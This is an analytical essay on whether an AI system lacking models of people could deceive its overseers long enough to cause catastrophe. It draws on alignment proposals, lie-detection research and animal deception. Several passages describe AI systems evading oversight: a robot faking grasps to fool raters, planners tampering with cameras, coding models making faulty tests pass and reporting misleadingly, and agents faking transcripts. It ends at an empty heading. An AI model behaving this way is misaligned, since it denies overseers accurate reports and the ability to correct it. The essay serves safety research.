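# Whether a Short-Lived Deception of Human Overseers Could Be Enough for Catastrophe

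## AI built without models of people, and the claim that its deceptions would not last

Developers of advanced AI systems rely on overseers, the people or organisations that can correct a system or stop it. An overseer reads the system's outputs, approves some of them and changes the system when something looks wrong. This fails if the system can get bad work past the overseer. Since the mid-2010s, some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed limiting what a system knows about people. A system that excels at chemistry but knows almost nothing about human psychology should be a poor manipulator.

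An AI built without models of people might still fool someone, if only by luck. But perhaps it could not keep fooling them, because it could not track what they had learned since. Whether that limit protects anyone depends on how much damage a single deception can do before people notice it.

### The terms, in a house with bad wiring

An electrician wires a new house with cable too thin for the load and plasters neatly over it. The building inspector judges by the finish and passes the house. The inspector is the overseer, and the neat plaster is an *exploit*, a way of getting people to believe something false or approve something by mistake, which works until they learn to recognise it. After a few reports of smoking sockets, inspectors start unscrewing the covers, and the trick stops working. The *window* is the time from the first house wrongly passed until the inspectors have noticed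 the trick and corrected for it. If a house burns down with a family inside during the window, the harm is irreversible, because discovering the bad cable doesn't undo it. A *catastrophe* is irreversible harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

In an AI system, a *human model* is information that lets the system predict what people believe, want or will do. The electrician's human model is what he knows about inspectors. If he has a good one and hears that inspectors now open the sockets, he runs thick cable for the last half-metre behind each socket. Without one, he just keeps plastering neatly. But he could have got the first house through inspection without thinking about inspectors at all, perhaps because he likes neat plaster. Deception in this loose sense requires neither intent nor an understanding of psychology, and any argument that a system cannot deceive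 its way to catastrophe has to cover it.

### The proposal

Kumar and Garrabrant set out the case for avoiding human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. (By Garrabrant's account he ranted at Kumar, and Kumar wrote it up.)

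Much safety research at the time aimed AI systems at human values indirectly, by having them learn from what people say, choose or approve of. A system trained this way acquires a model of those people. Kumar and Garrabrant call all such models human models, along with models that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour. Their example is a highly accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a predictor captures what people approve of with limited information and limited time to think, which causes problems when it differs from what they would want on reflection.

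Suppose a city wants an advanced AI system to design its mass transit. The engineers are not sure the system is safe, so they run it in a sandbox on data from an imaginary city, then from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the engineers should now build one depends on whether the system models people. If it does not, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it does, the system may have designed for the engineers' approval even if the transit works less well, and the engineers can check the design only with their own judgement.

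Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces 100 designs, 20 of them good, and engineers approve 18 of the good ones. If the system has a model of transit but not of engineers, perhaps 4 of the 80 bad designs happen to look good and are approved too, so 18 of the 22 approved designs (82%) are sound. If it has a model of what engineers like, perhaps 60 of the bad designs look good, and only 18 of the 78 approved (23%) are sound. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the difference as the loss of an *independent audit*. The mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement (roughly, how well one can be predicted from the other) has gone up, so approval is weaker evidence that a design is sound, much as a test score is a weaker measure of a pupil's knowledge when the pupil has studied only past tests.

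Auditors still pass four bad designs in the better case. That number can also rise without the system learning anything about people. When auditors find a flawed design, they reject it, debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this effect, which they call "outer-loop optimisation". They think this pressure is much weaker than when the system itself optimises against a model of its judges, because it acts less often.

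Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar claim about deliberate misbehaviour. An advanced system might hack into supposedly secure systems, hide its intentions and activity, or manipulate people, and all of this is "much easier" with a good psychological model. Such a model lets the system infer which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its actions. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A system with accurate knowledge of people is only a small design change away from one that uses that knowledge against them, and a first attempt at advanced AI may well contain small unintended changes.

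Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, made an earlier proposal for keeping a system ignorant. His "knowledge metering" would strip a learning system down to its bare ability to learn, then control what information goes in. This can reliably keep some knowledge out. No system can guess the vocabulary of Chinese or English from sources that contain no language, and a system that restarts from a saved state after each task cannot accumulate what the tasks reveal. But Drexler admits that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world.

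Arbital, an online collection of articles on AI alignment, describes a closely related design called the "behaviorist genie". This AI may represent minds only through an approved class of limited models, but its understanding of material objects and technology can grow without restriction. One of several aims is to prevent it from deceiving and manipulating its programmers. The requirements are severe, because the designers need a reliable way to tell every time the AI is modelling a human, including when it models any of the many things on Earth that humans have partly affected. Arbital claims only that the restriction would plausibly make a safe system significantly easier to build, and most of the work of making the system accept correction would remain. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under the entry that the idea was too unlikely to become relevant to deserve thought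 until the more urgent problems had been dealt with.

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves list difficulties with building AI without models of people. It is unclear how to put such a system to good use, since solving a problem in theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing does not by itself produce a good future. The system would also get information about people from its tasks. The specification for a transit system includes passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of its designer. They write that their arguments are "not intended to be decisive".

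### What Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about

Garrabrant returned to the subject in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, recorded on 28 February 2021 and published as a transcript that August. His main reason had changed. He still thought that modelling people was "close" to manipulating them, but he now meant that an overseer looking inside the system would have trouble telling the two apart.

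Garrabrant thought that twenty years of hard work might produce tools that could inspect a system's internal reasoning and distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people. He saw no hope of tools that could distinguish a system that models people in order to manipulate them from one that models them in order to help as intended. On this view, overseers should forbid a system from thinking about people at all, because they could check whether it was complying. This argument is separate from the claim that ignorance of people makes a system clumsy.

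Shah agreed that some tasks push a system towards modelling people and that it might be wise not to build AI for those tasks. But he argued that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task and much less on the source of its training feedback. A physics system, for example, could learn from human feedback and still know little about humans. Garrabrant replied that it depends on what the feedback is about. If people judge only results, the results can be fairly independent of people. If people also judge the steps by which the system reached its answer, the feedback contains a lot of information about how people think, and the system will pick it up.

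Shah agreed, and said he hadn't appreciated this when the conversation began. He guessed that feedback on the process might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, a number he said he had made up, but would add perhaps 1% in a sales or marketing system.

He did not change sides after this concession, because a system that gets no feedback on its process and learns from results alone has to use something like an evolutionary search to discover how to reason, and what it discovers may be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant granted that this was a real danger. He said the two approaches had different kinds of risk, was not confident which was safer, and wanted research on both because neither satisfied him. Shah would not have put resources into avoiding human models, and he judged the route through human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to work.

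Shah also thought the benefit would shrink as systems improved. A very capable system with goals would seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, which includes people. It might then learn about them very fast.

### The vigilance argument

The claim that deceptions by such a system would not last goes a good deal further than anything in the written proposals. It can be reconstructed like this:

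1. A system without a human model cannot adjust a deception to what its targets have learned.
2. People learn, so those whom an exploit has fooled come to recognise it.
3. So each deception lasts only for a window.
4. Catastrophe needs a deception that outlasts the window.

Therefore a system without a human model cannot deceive its overseers into catastrophe.

The name refers to *epistemic vigilance*, the psychologists' term for how people check what they are told and whom they trust. This is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to Kumar and Garrabrant or to Arbital. They claim that avoiding human models makes manipulation harder or safety easier to achieve, which does not rule out a catastrophe in the near future.

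Shah came closest to making the stronger version of this claim, in the same conversation, while stating the best case for an approach he did not favour. He said that a system that knows nothing about people will not succeed at a treacherous turn (behaving well until it is strong enough to win, then turning on its overseers), because success requires modelling people. He mostly accepted this for systems somewhat smarter than humans and doubted it for systems far beyond that. His version involves no learning and no window of successful deception, because it rules out even the first success, whereas the vigilance argument allows a first success and relies on people to recover.

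The proposal itself describes two ways Premise 1 could fail. If the system learns about people from its tasks, it has some model of them after all. If overseers reject every failure they spot and keep retraining, the process as a whole adjusts to what they have learned, even though no single version of the system does. Premise 2 looks safer, at least for people who survive the exploit and find out what happened. But a system might stumble on a second exploit as the first stops working, so that people are always being deceived even though each deception is short.

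Suppose all of that comes out in the argument's favour. The conclusion still does not follow without premise 4, and premise 4 needs restating, since a window ends by definition when people have noticed the exploit and corrected for it. No deception outlasts its own window. The premise has to mean that the harm takes longer than the correction. Write *W* for the length of an exploit's window and *H* for the time from the exploit's first success until it has led to irreversible harm on a catastrophic scale. The argument then requires

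*H* > *W*

for every exploit that the system might hit upon. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that *W* is finite. A window of ten years is finite, and so is a window of ten minutes, and neither figure means anything until somebody supplies *H*.

So the argument depends most on premise 4, which the proposal does least to support. Taking psychology out of a system plausibly shortens *W*, because the system cannot revise a trick that is failing, but it does not change *H*. How fast harm becomes irreversible depends on what the overseers approved and what it does in the world, and Kumar and Garrabrant and Arbital have in mind using such systems to develop advanced technology. Shah illustrated the benefit by saying that a system that had never learned much about people would be less likely to trick them into launching nuclear weapons. But such a trick would have to work only once to cause catastrophe,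 even if the people it fooled learned from it the same afternoon.

Anyone who asserts premise 4 assumes something close to what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm, but keeping a system ignorant of people does not create that setting.

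## What makes a deception short-lived

To compare *H*, the time until the harm is irreversible, with *W*, the length of an exploit's window, one has to know when the window closes. Suppose one building inspector discovers thin cable behind neat plaster. He won't fall for it again, but that afternoon a colleague across town passes another house with the same fault. A strict definition avoids this problem: an exploit's lifetime runs from its first success to the last moment at which it could still fool anyone whose mistake matters. (Somebody will always fall for it eventually, so in practice one would settle for a very low success rate.)

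People who say that a deception "decays" can mean at least four things:

- One person stops falling for it. The inspector who found the cable now opens the sockets.
- The news reaches everyone. The city sends out a bulletin, and every inspector reads it.
- Overseers close the trick. Electricians now have to leave the sockets open until the inspection is over, so plaster no longer fools even a new inspector who missed the bulletin.
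- Overseers close a whole class of tricks. Inspectors put a heavy load on each circuit and measure how far the voltage drops. This catches thin cable however the electrician hid it, even if he ran thick cable for the last half-metre.

The vigilance argument's conclusion covers every deception, but the rule about open sockets deals with only one, so the argument needs the load test. An electrician who kept finding new ways to hide thin cable could get badly wired houses past the inspectors most weeks of the year, even if no single trick lasted. Premise 2 says that people learn to recognise an exploit that has fooled them, which gives no reason to think they will recognise one they have never seen.

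### Pictures that work for 63 milliseconds

Some exploits use almost no knowledge of the people they fool. Small changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition network mistake a school bus for an ostrich, and such "adversarial examples" often fool networks the attacker has never had access to. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these images also fool people.

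The researchers took ten image-recognition networks and gave each a first layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. They then computed alterations that pushed all ten networks towards a wrong answer, such as "dog" for a cat. Next, 38 people sorted pictures into one of two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage) by pressing a button. Each picture stayed on screen for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, before a burst of high-contrast noise replaced it.

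Most people made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the clean ones: 29 of 35 subjects with the pets, 19 of 24 with the spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 with the vegetables. To check whether the alterations had simply made the pictures worse, Elsayed and colleagues also added each alteration upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but hardly affects a network. Average accuracy was lower with the alteration the right way up, clearly for pets and vegetables but only marginally for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups, they chose the targeted class more often than chance.

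The networks had no information about what anyone believes or wants. The blur gave them some information about eyes, based on measurements from macaques, but none about what a viewer has learned.

People who could look for as long as they liked generally identified the animal correctly, so each picture deceives a person only until they take a proper look. But looking properly at one altered picture of a spider doesn't protect them from the next if that one is also shown only briefly. A rule against deciding on a glance would prevent deception by any picture made this way, even for people who had never heard of adversarial examples. It may not prevent deception by other kinds of pictures. Elsayed and colleagues point out that people with time to look may be more robust in general, or they may be just as vulnerable to alterations that cannot be computed from networks of this kind.

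### A hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human judgements. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, usually within three to five seconds. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to score well on those predictions.

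OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It tricked the raters by putting its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters preferred movements that looked like grasping, and training reinforced those movements, so the robot did not need any notion of what a rater can see.

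This case is imperfect because a network that predicts raters' choices is a human model, and very close to the example Kumar and Garrabrant give. But the network learned only from which clips people preferred, with no information about why. A rater could have taught the robot the same trick by scoring it directly.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. After that, the trick no longer worked on any rater, including new ones. The lines would not help raters spot a hand that closed round the object too loosely to lift it. Christiano and colleagues also found that people have to keep judging clips throughout training. When people judged clips only at the beginning, agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour, such as playing endless rallies in Pong without trying to score. Fresh judgements correct an agent that exploits the predictor's mistakes, but not one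 that exploits the raters' own mistakes, because the raters keep approving what it does.

Much larger models still have this problem. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them. They mostly left out staged tests of deception, so researchers came across most of these cases while trying to do something else. They conclude that foundation models, which are large models trained on internet-scale data, still have the problem and can make it worse. Anecdotes can't show how common it is.

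*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports how often coding models that cheated told the user about a conflict between the specification and a test. GPT-5.6 never edited the test. When it cheated, it rewrote its solution until the faulty test passed, then reported that all tests passed, which was true but misleading. It clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of these episodes. Kimi K3 did so in 84% of its cheating episodes, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none.

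These models know a great deal about people, so their behaviour is poor evidence about a system that doesn't. But this trick needs no such knowledge, because it works whenever approval depends on visible tests. The paper suggests adding tests that are drawn from the specification and hidden from the agent. These would catch code that passes the visible tests but breaks the specification, as far as the hidden tests cover it. They are meant to block this whole class of tricks, though the paper cautions that somebody should measure how well they work.

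### When the instrument is wrong

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses these predictions to search for actions whose results will look good to people on camera, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. In the standard example, cameras monitor a diamond in a vault and still show a diamond after a robber has taken the real one.

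Even an overseer who reasons perfectly will reach a false conclusion from a false picture. The ways people judge whether a speaker is honest don't help here, because nobody is speaking. To produce the false picture, a system needs to know about lenses and light. The proposals for AI without human models still allow it to learn this kind of ordinary physics.

Discovering the deception doesn't end it either. Overseers who discover the theft learn that camera images can be faked, but the next false image looks just as convincing as the last. If they installed another sensor, the planner would favour actions that also produce good readings on the new sensor, and some of those actions would be tampering too.

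The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an attempt to detect all such deceptions without having to anticipate each one. Researchers would start with cases in which a diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault, and work out how the system's internal computation predicts that image. In a new case, they would check whether the same explanation still holds. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes, so the check would detect the swap. It would also detect a tampered camera.

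Nobody had made this work when the centre described it. The centre lacked an adequate definition of "explanation" and saw a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. It also noted that raising the alarm may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

Faked instruments occur in practice as well as in thought experiments. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) cites the diesel emissions scandal, in which software in cars detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. The software didn't need to understand what a regulator was, because the people who wrote it did.

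Overseers of AI agents use transcripts, the records of what the agents did, as one of their main tools. Wijk and colleagues (2026), cited in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found that at least 20% of agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) classifies tampering with test environments and scoring methods as a form of deception, possibly the most dangerous one, because it damages oversight itself.

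### Birds that change their call

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, follows other animals while they feed. When it sees a predator it gives an alarm call, and the others run for cover. Sometimes it gives a false alarm and steals the food they leave behind.

The drongo's victims do learn, up to a point. In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) played alarm calls to 22 pied babblers, a species that drongos often rob. Each bird heard three calls, 20 minutes apart. Babblers that heard the same call three times went back to their food sooner after the third, but those whose third call was of a different type stayed away as long as before.

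Drongos take advantage of this. An average drongo has 17 alarm calls, and most of the recorded types are imitations of other species. Flower and colleagues watched 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, and the drongos changed their call about 74% of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failure, when a new call worked better than the old one.

A rule such as "if the call failed, try another" would be enough to produce this pattern. Flower and colleagues leave open whether drongos have anything more sophisticated, such as an idea of what their victims think. Flower told National Geographic that the answer might show how apparently complex behaviour can come from simple mechanisms. The study also compares the birds with the organisms that cause malaria and sleeping sickness, which certainly have no theory of mind but evade the immune system by changing their surface proteins.

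Premise 1 has a serious problem, because a system without a human model can adjust a deception to what its targets have learned if it finds out whether the last attempt worked and has something else to try. A defender of the premise could reply that a record of failed attempts counts as a human model because it helps predict what people will do. But then developers would have to keep the system from finding out whether people had approved its work, and discarding the versions that fail inspection also passes on that information.

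Some animals have defences against a whole class of deceptions. Siberian jays have neighbours that give false warnings to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays, which fled sooner and returned later when the caller was a former group member than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. A neighbour could not overcome this defence by learning more calls, because the jays' response depends on who is calling. Tufted capuchin monkeys often ignore alarm calls they hear while competing for food, as Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) note in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*.

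Babblers probably keep listening to drongos because the true alarms are useful. With a drongo on watch, the animals around it spend less time looking out for predators and find more food. Overseers are in a similar position. They could prevent every class of deception at once by never believing anything the system produces, but then there would be no point in running it.

### When new exploits replace old ones

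Suppose that every exploit dies quickly but new ones keep turning up. They arrive at random at an average rate *r*, and each lasts for a time *L*. An exploit is live now if at least one arrived within the last *L*. The average number of arrivals in that time is *rL*, and if arrivals are independent, the chance of there being none is exp(−*rL*). So at least one exploit is live for a share

1 − exp(−*rL*)

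of the time. The formula still holds if some exploits last longer than others, with *L* as the average.

With one new exploit every 30 days, each lasting three days, the share is about 10%. With ten every 30 days it is about 63%. Ten exploits of three days each add up to 30 days, and overseers get some days free of deception only because the exploits happen to overlap. (Three days is an invented figure. How long people really take to discover a deception is an empirical question.)

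Overlaps also join short deceptions into longer ones. An unbroken run lasts (exp(*rL*) − 1)/*r* on average. When each exploit lasts three days, the average run is 3.2 days with one new exploit a month, 5.2 days with ten a month, and 19 days with one a day. If successive exploits hide the same fault, as when the electrician keeps finding new ways to conceal the same cable, *H* has to exceed the whole run, not just each *W*.

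The formula also shows where keeping a system ignorant of people could help most. In the invented transit example, a system with a model of the engineers got 15 times as many bad designs past them. If keeping the system ignorant cut *r* by the same factor, ten exploits a month would become two every three months, and the share would fall from 63% to about 6%. That large improvement would come from having fewer exploits, whereas the vigilance argument relies on each one being brief.

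All of this assumes that exploits arrive independently and that people learn nothing from one exploit that helps them with the next. A system that switches to a new trick when one fails, as a drongo does, breaks the first assumption. If each failure leads to a new trick after one day, and each trick lasts three days, overseers are deceived three days out of every four until the tricks run out. A system that saved an exploit for later would also break the first assumption.

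Suppose learning does carry over, and each discovery makes people 20% quicker to deal with the next exploit. The exploits then last 3 days, 2.4 days, 1.92 days and so on, and these lifetimes never add up to more than 15 days, however many exploits arrive. That is nearly as good as closing the class, but it depends on people getting faster without limit. If nobody can ever deal with an exploit in less than a day, and ten arrive each month, at least one will still be live about 28% of the time.

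What overseers learn from one exploit may also help mainly against others that were already easy to spot. Suppose nine in ten exploits last one day and the tenth lasts 21 days, so the average is still three days. If overseers find a way to block all the one-day exploits, they remove nine tenths of the exploits they face. At the original rate of ten exploits a month, the share of time with at least one live exploit then falls from 63% to 50%.

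## How people find out they have been deceived, and how long it takes

Premise 2 of the vigilance argument is that people learn they have been deceived. This is true, but they mostly learn it later. In laboratory tests, people who watch a stranger talk do only slightly better than chance at telling whether the stranger is lying. Outside the laboratory, they usually discover a lie hours, weeks or months after they first believed it, because somebody tells them or evidence turns up.

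How long a deception goes undetected depends more on how soon evidence reaches people than on how sharp they are. Measured periods range from under a day for an average phishing campaign to most of a year for an unknown software flaw.

### Epistemic vigilance

The term "epistemic vigilance" comes from Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*. Their argument is evolutionary. Listening to other people is immensely useful, but speakers talk to affect their listeners, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth. If listeners had no protection, bad information might cancel out everything they gained by listening. Because people still talk and listen, Sperber and colleagues conclude that people can adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. They call several of their assumptions rather speculative.

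Some of this checking concerns the source, who has to be both competent and well-meaning to be reliable. If a colleague tells the building inspector that an electrician does careful work, the inspector may wonder whether the colleague knows anything about wiring and whether he is related to the electrician.

People also check what they are told against what they already believe. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. This check takes little effort because it uses only beliefs that already came to mind while you were working out what Lucy meant, so it can miss a clash with something you know but weren't thinking about. An exploit that looks like what an overseer expected to see would probably pass this check.

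Researchers disagree about whether people check what they hear by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people first believe what they hear and only then examine it. They showed people statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When people were distracted during a "false" signal, they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a monishna was. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found that people did not automatically believe them.

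People put little effort into checking claims that seem irrelevant to them. An overseer who approves four hundred routine outputs a week has little reason to care about most of them, and so will probably not check them carefully.

Vigilance also works less well across a whole population. A person who hears the same claim from ten people may count them as ten separate witnesses even if they all got it from one source. Sperber and colleagues think people notice such problems when they are obvious, as they often are face to face, but overlook them when information passes through long chains of people. Institutions can do better by questioning witnesses in court, having scientists review each other's papers, and examining people before admitting them to a profession. These procedures combine many people's judgement with measuring instruments and statistical tests.

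Overseers of AI systems can work in the same way, with logs, tests and colleagues who argue with them. An organisation may therefore detect deception better than one person could alone, but it loses much of this advantage if its instruments give false readings, as with the faked camera images.

### Whether listeners keep speakers honest

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, accepts that people watch for lies but denies that this protects them much. He thinks most of the evidence for vigilance shows only that people watch for lies, not that they catch them. For example, Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked, and trustworthiness ratings in the two conditions agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.73). This shows that people judge trustworthiness very fast, but not that they judge it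 correctly. Baby-faced people tend to seem more trustworthy, though there is no apparent reason to think they are.

One set of experiments found that young children can use a warning about a liar, but it too didn't test whether they can spot a liar without one. Three-year-olds preferred information from a puppet described as kind to information from one described as mean. When the experimenter said that a puppet always told lies, children aged four and over worked out that the opposite of its statement was true.

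Liars also show very few signs of lying. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. The psychologist Aldert Vrij reviewed 46 studies that tested whether they do. Liars looked away more than people telling the truth in five of the studies and less in six, and there was no relationship in the other 35.

Michaelian argues that people still listen to one another because most people are honest most of the time. They are honest because lying puts their reputation at risk, may make them feel guilty, and takes effort. A liar has to invent a consistent story, hold back the truth and monitor both themselves and the listener. If lies are rare, believing people by default is a good policy, and a listener can reserve close checking for when a speaker behaves oddly.

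Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that listeners' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. If he is right, the rarity of lies is not evidence against vigilance. A shop may have few thefts because its customers are honest or because its cameras are good, and you can't tell which from the number of thefts.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Michaelian grants that people often discover lies afterwards and punish the liars, and that this helps keep speakers honest. He doesn't call this vigilance because he reserves the word for catching a lie as someone tells it. The remaining dispute is over how much people are honest because they fear exposure and how much because lying is unpleasant and hard work.

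Neither account is very reassuring about an AI system that cannot predict what people will do. If Michaelian is right, people are mostly safe because speakers find lying difficult and unpleasant, but a system that happens on a persuasive flaw feels no guilt and has no truth to hold back. If Sperber is right, vigilance keeps speakers honest largely because they expect listeners to check. Such a system cannot expect this, so the prospect of being caught will not deter it. Developers could penalise exposed deceptions in training, but that would also favour the ones they miss.

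Such a system may, however, be more like an incompetent speaker than a dishonest one. The electrician who simply likes neat plaster isn't lying. Michaelian limits his argument to honesty and leaves open whether people judge competence better. Shieber argues in *An Idle and Most False Imposition* that people are unreliable judges of both. He accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably tracks the truth. He thinks it responds to other qualities and proposes calling it "Machiavellian" instead of epistemic. Overseers who are vigilant in this way could be very suspicious and still suspect the wrong outputs.

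### Catching a lie as someone tells it

The standard figure for lie detection comes from Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis of judgements by 24,483 people. In a typical experiment, people watch recordings of strangers, about half of whom are lying, and say who is lying. Across the studies, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

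Overall accuracy depends on what share of the statements are lies. If nine statements in ten were true, the same people would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%), but they would still catch only 47% of the lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine and his colleagues named this the veracity effect. It follows from what he calls truth bias, the tendency to judge more than half of all messages honest, which he has found in all his research. High overall accuracy is therefore no evidence that a reviewer catches deceptions.

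Suppose overseers of an AI system had the same skill, and 50 of every 1,000 reports they read were deceptive (an invented number). They would flag about 24 of the deceptive reports and about 370 of the honest ones, so only about 6% of the flagged reports would be deceptive. Overseers who investigated every flagged report would spend nearly all their time on honest ones, but if they gave up investigating, they would miss all 50 deceptive reports.

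Warning people to be suspicious does not improve their overall accuracy. Levine and his co-workers found that suspicious people catch more lies but reject more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out. A warning can still be worthwhile if missing a lie is far worse than rejecting a truth, as it would be for an output that could cause a catastrophe.

Training and experience don't help much either, which is a problem for a premise about learning. Levine thinks a few people lie so badly that almost anyone can tell, while most give nothing useful away. His explanation, which Michaelian adopts, compares lie detection to an exam with 100 true-or-false questions, where ten are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other 90 are so hard that everyone guesses. Nearly everybody scores about 55, as they would if each student knew a tenth of the material and guessed the rest. Levine's explanation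 fits the finding that speakers differ much more in how believable they are than judges differ in skill.

If the same holds for exploits, the ones overseers catch in progress are probably clumsy, and catching them may not prepare overseers for the rest.

People's low accuracy at detecting lies does not seem to come from studying unmotivated students who lie on request. Hartwig and Bond found lies equally detectable whether or not the speakers were strongly motivated, whether or not they were students, and whatever the setting. Shieber cites a review by Sternglanz and colleagues that draws on this analysis to argue against the idea that people are better at detecting real lies.

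People's low accuracy at detecting lies does seem to come from having nothing to go on except the speaker. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) describes experiments that gave some people more information. Across eight experiments by Blair and colleagues, people who could observe only the speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time, against 75% for people who also knew something about the context. In an experiment by Bond and colleagues, people who could only watch the speaker were right 51% of the time. Those who also knew whether the speaker had an incentive to lie were right 76% of the time, and those who knew only about the incentive were right 97% of the time.

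Seeing the speaker made them worse at telling who was lying. Incentives must have been an unusually good guide in that experiment, so nobody should expect 97% elsewhere. Similarly, an inspector can learn more about wiring from the voltage drop under a heavy load than from the finish on the plaster. An overseer who has such a measurement may do better to ignore how convincing the output looks.

### How lies come out afterwards

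In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. Most had learned of it from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a contradiction with something they already knew. Few had noticed anything in the liar's behaviour. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students had typically discovered the lie hours, weeks or months later. Sánchez and colleagues report that Masip and Sánchez later combined four such studies and found that 82% of the clues people mentioned came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour itself.

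Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, got a different result. They first asked 70 students how lies can be detected, then how they themselves had detected lies. Among the 26 who described a specific lie, the average number of behavioural clues fell from 4.8 in the first answer to 3.1 in the second, while outside clues rose from 0.3 to 1.8. This shift is in the direction that Park's results suggest, but these students still gave more behavioural clues than outside ones. An earlier study used the same procedure with middle-aged people, many of them police officers, and found mostly outside clues, so the order of the questions can't explain the different result.

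Memory may distort all these answers. To rely less on memory, Sánchez and colleagues ran a ten-week study in which people filled in an online survey each time they thought they had detected a lie. Many of the lies came to light unexpectedly, often through outside evidence. In the researchers' example, Lucy tells her boyfriend that she has to study all weekend, and he has no reason to doubt her until he sees a photograph of her dancing at a party on Saturday night. People who did become suspicious paid attention to behaviour and also looked for outside evidence, which was more useful.

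Levine built these findings into truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe what they hear without considering that it might be false. This usually leads them to the truth, because most communication is honest, but it leaves them open to occasional deceit (Levine, 2014). They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction with what they know. The prompt may come long after the lie, and it has to be strong enough to make them look into the matter.

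Chris Street, another lie detection researcher, explains the same behaviour differently. He thinks people who judge most statements true are making a sensible guess. When they have no useful evidence about a particular statement, they rely on their general knowledge that most statements are honest. In an experiment by Street and colleagues, people relied more on such general knowledge as the clues about individual statements became less informative.

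The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Street is right, telling overseers that a system often produces deceptive outputs should make them trust all its outputs less. If Levine is right, telling them may have little effect unless something about a particular output prompts them to use that knowledge, so the organisation would do better to make certain checks compulsory. Under either explanation, a first deception that leaves no clue is likely to succeed.

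The length of such a deception is hard to estimate because people cannot report lies they never discovered. Suppose that out of 100 lies, people discover 30 within a week and another 30 later, and never discover the remaining 40. A survey can capture only the 60 discovered lies, so the median delay in the survey will be about a week. But the median for all 100 lies is the time people take to discover 50 of them, which may be years. Reported delays of hours, weeks or months therefore cover only the lies that people discovered, and the delays for all lies are probably longer.

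A lie may come out because the liar confesses or the liar's friends talk. An AI system whose flawed work is persuasive by luck has nothing to confess, and perhaps nobody else knows about the flaw. Overseers must then rely on physical evidence, which may not appear until the flaw causes harm, as when bad wiring makes a socket smoke. If overseers learn of a deception only through the harm it does, they cannot discover it before the harm begins.

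### Phishing campaigns and software flaws

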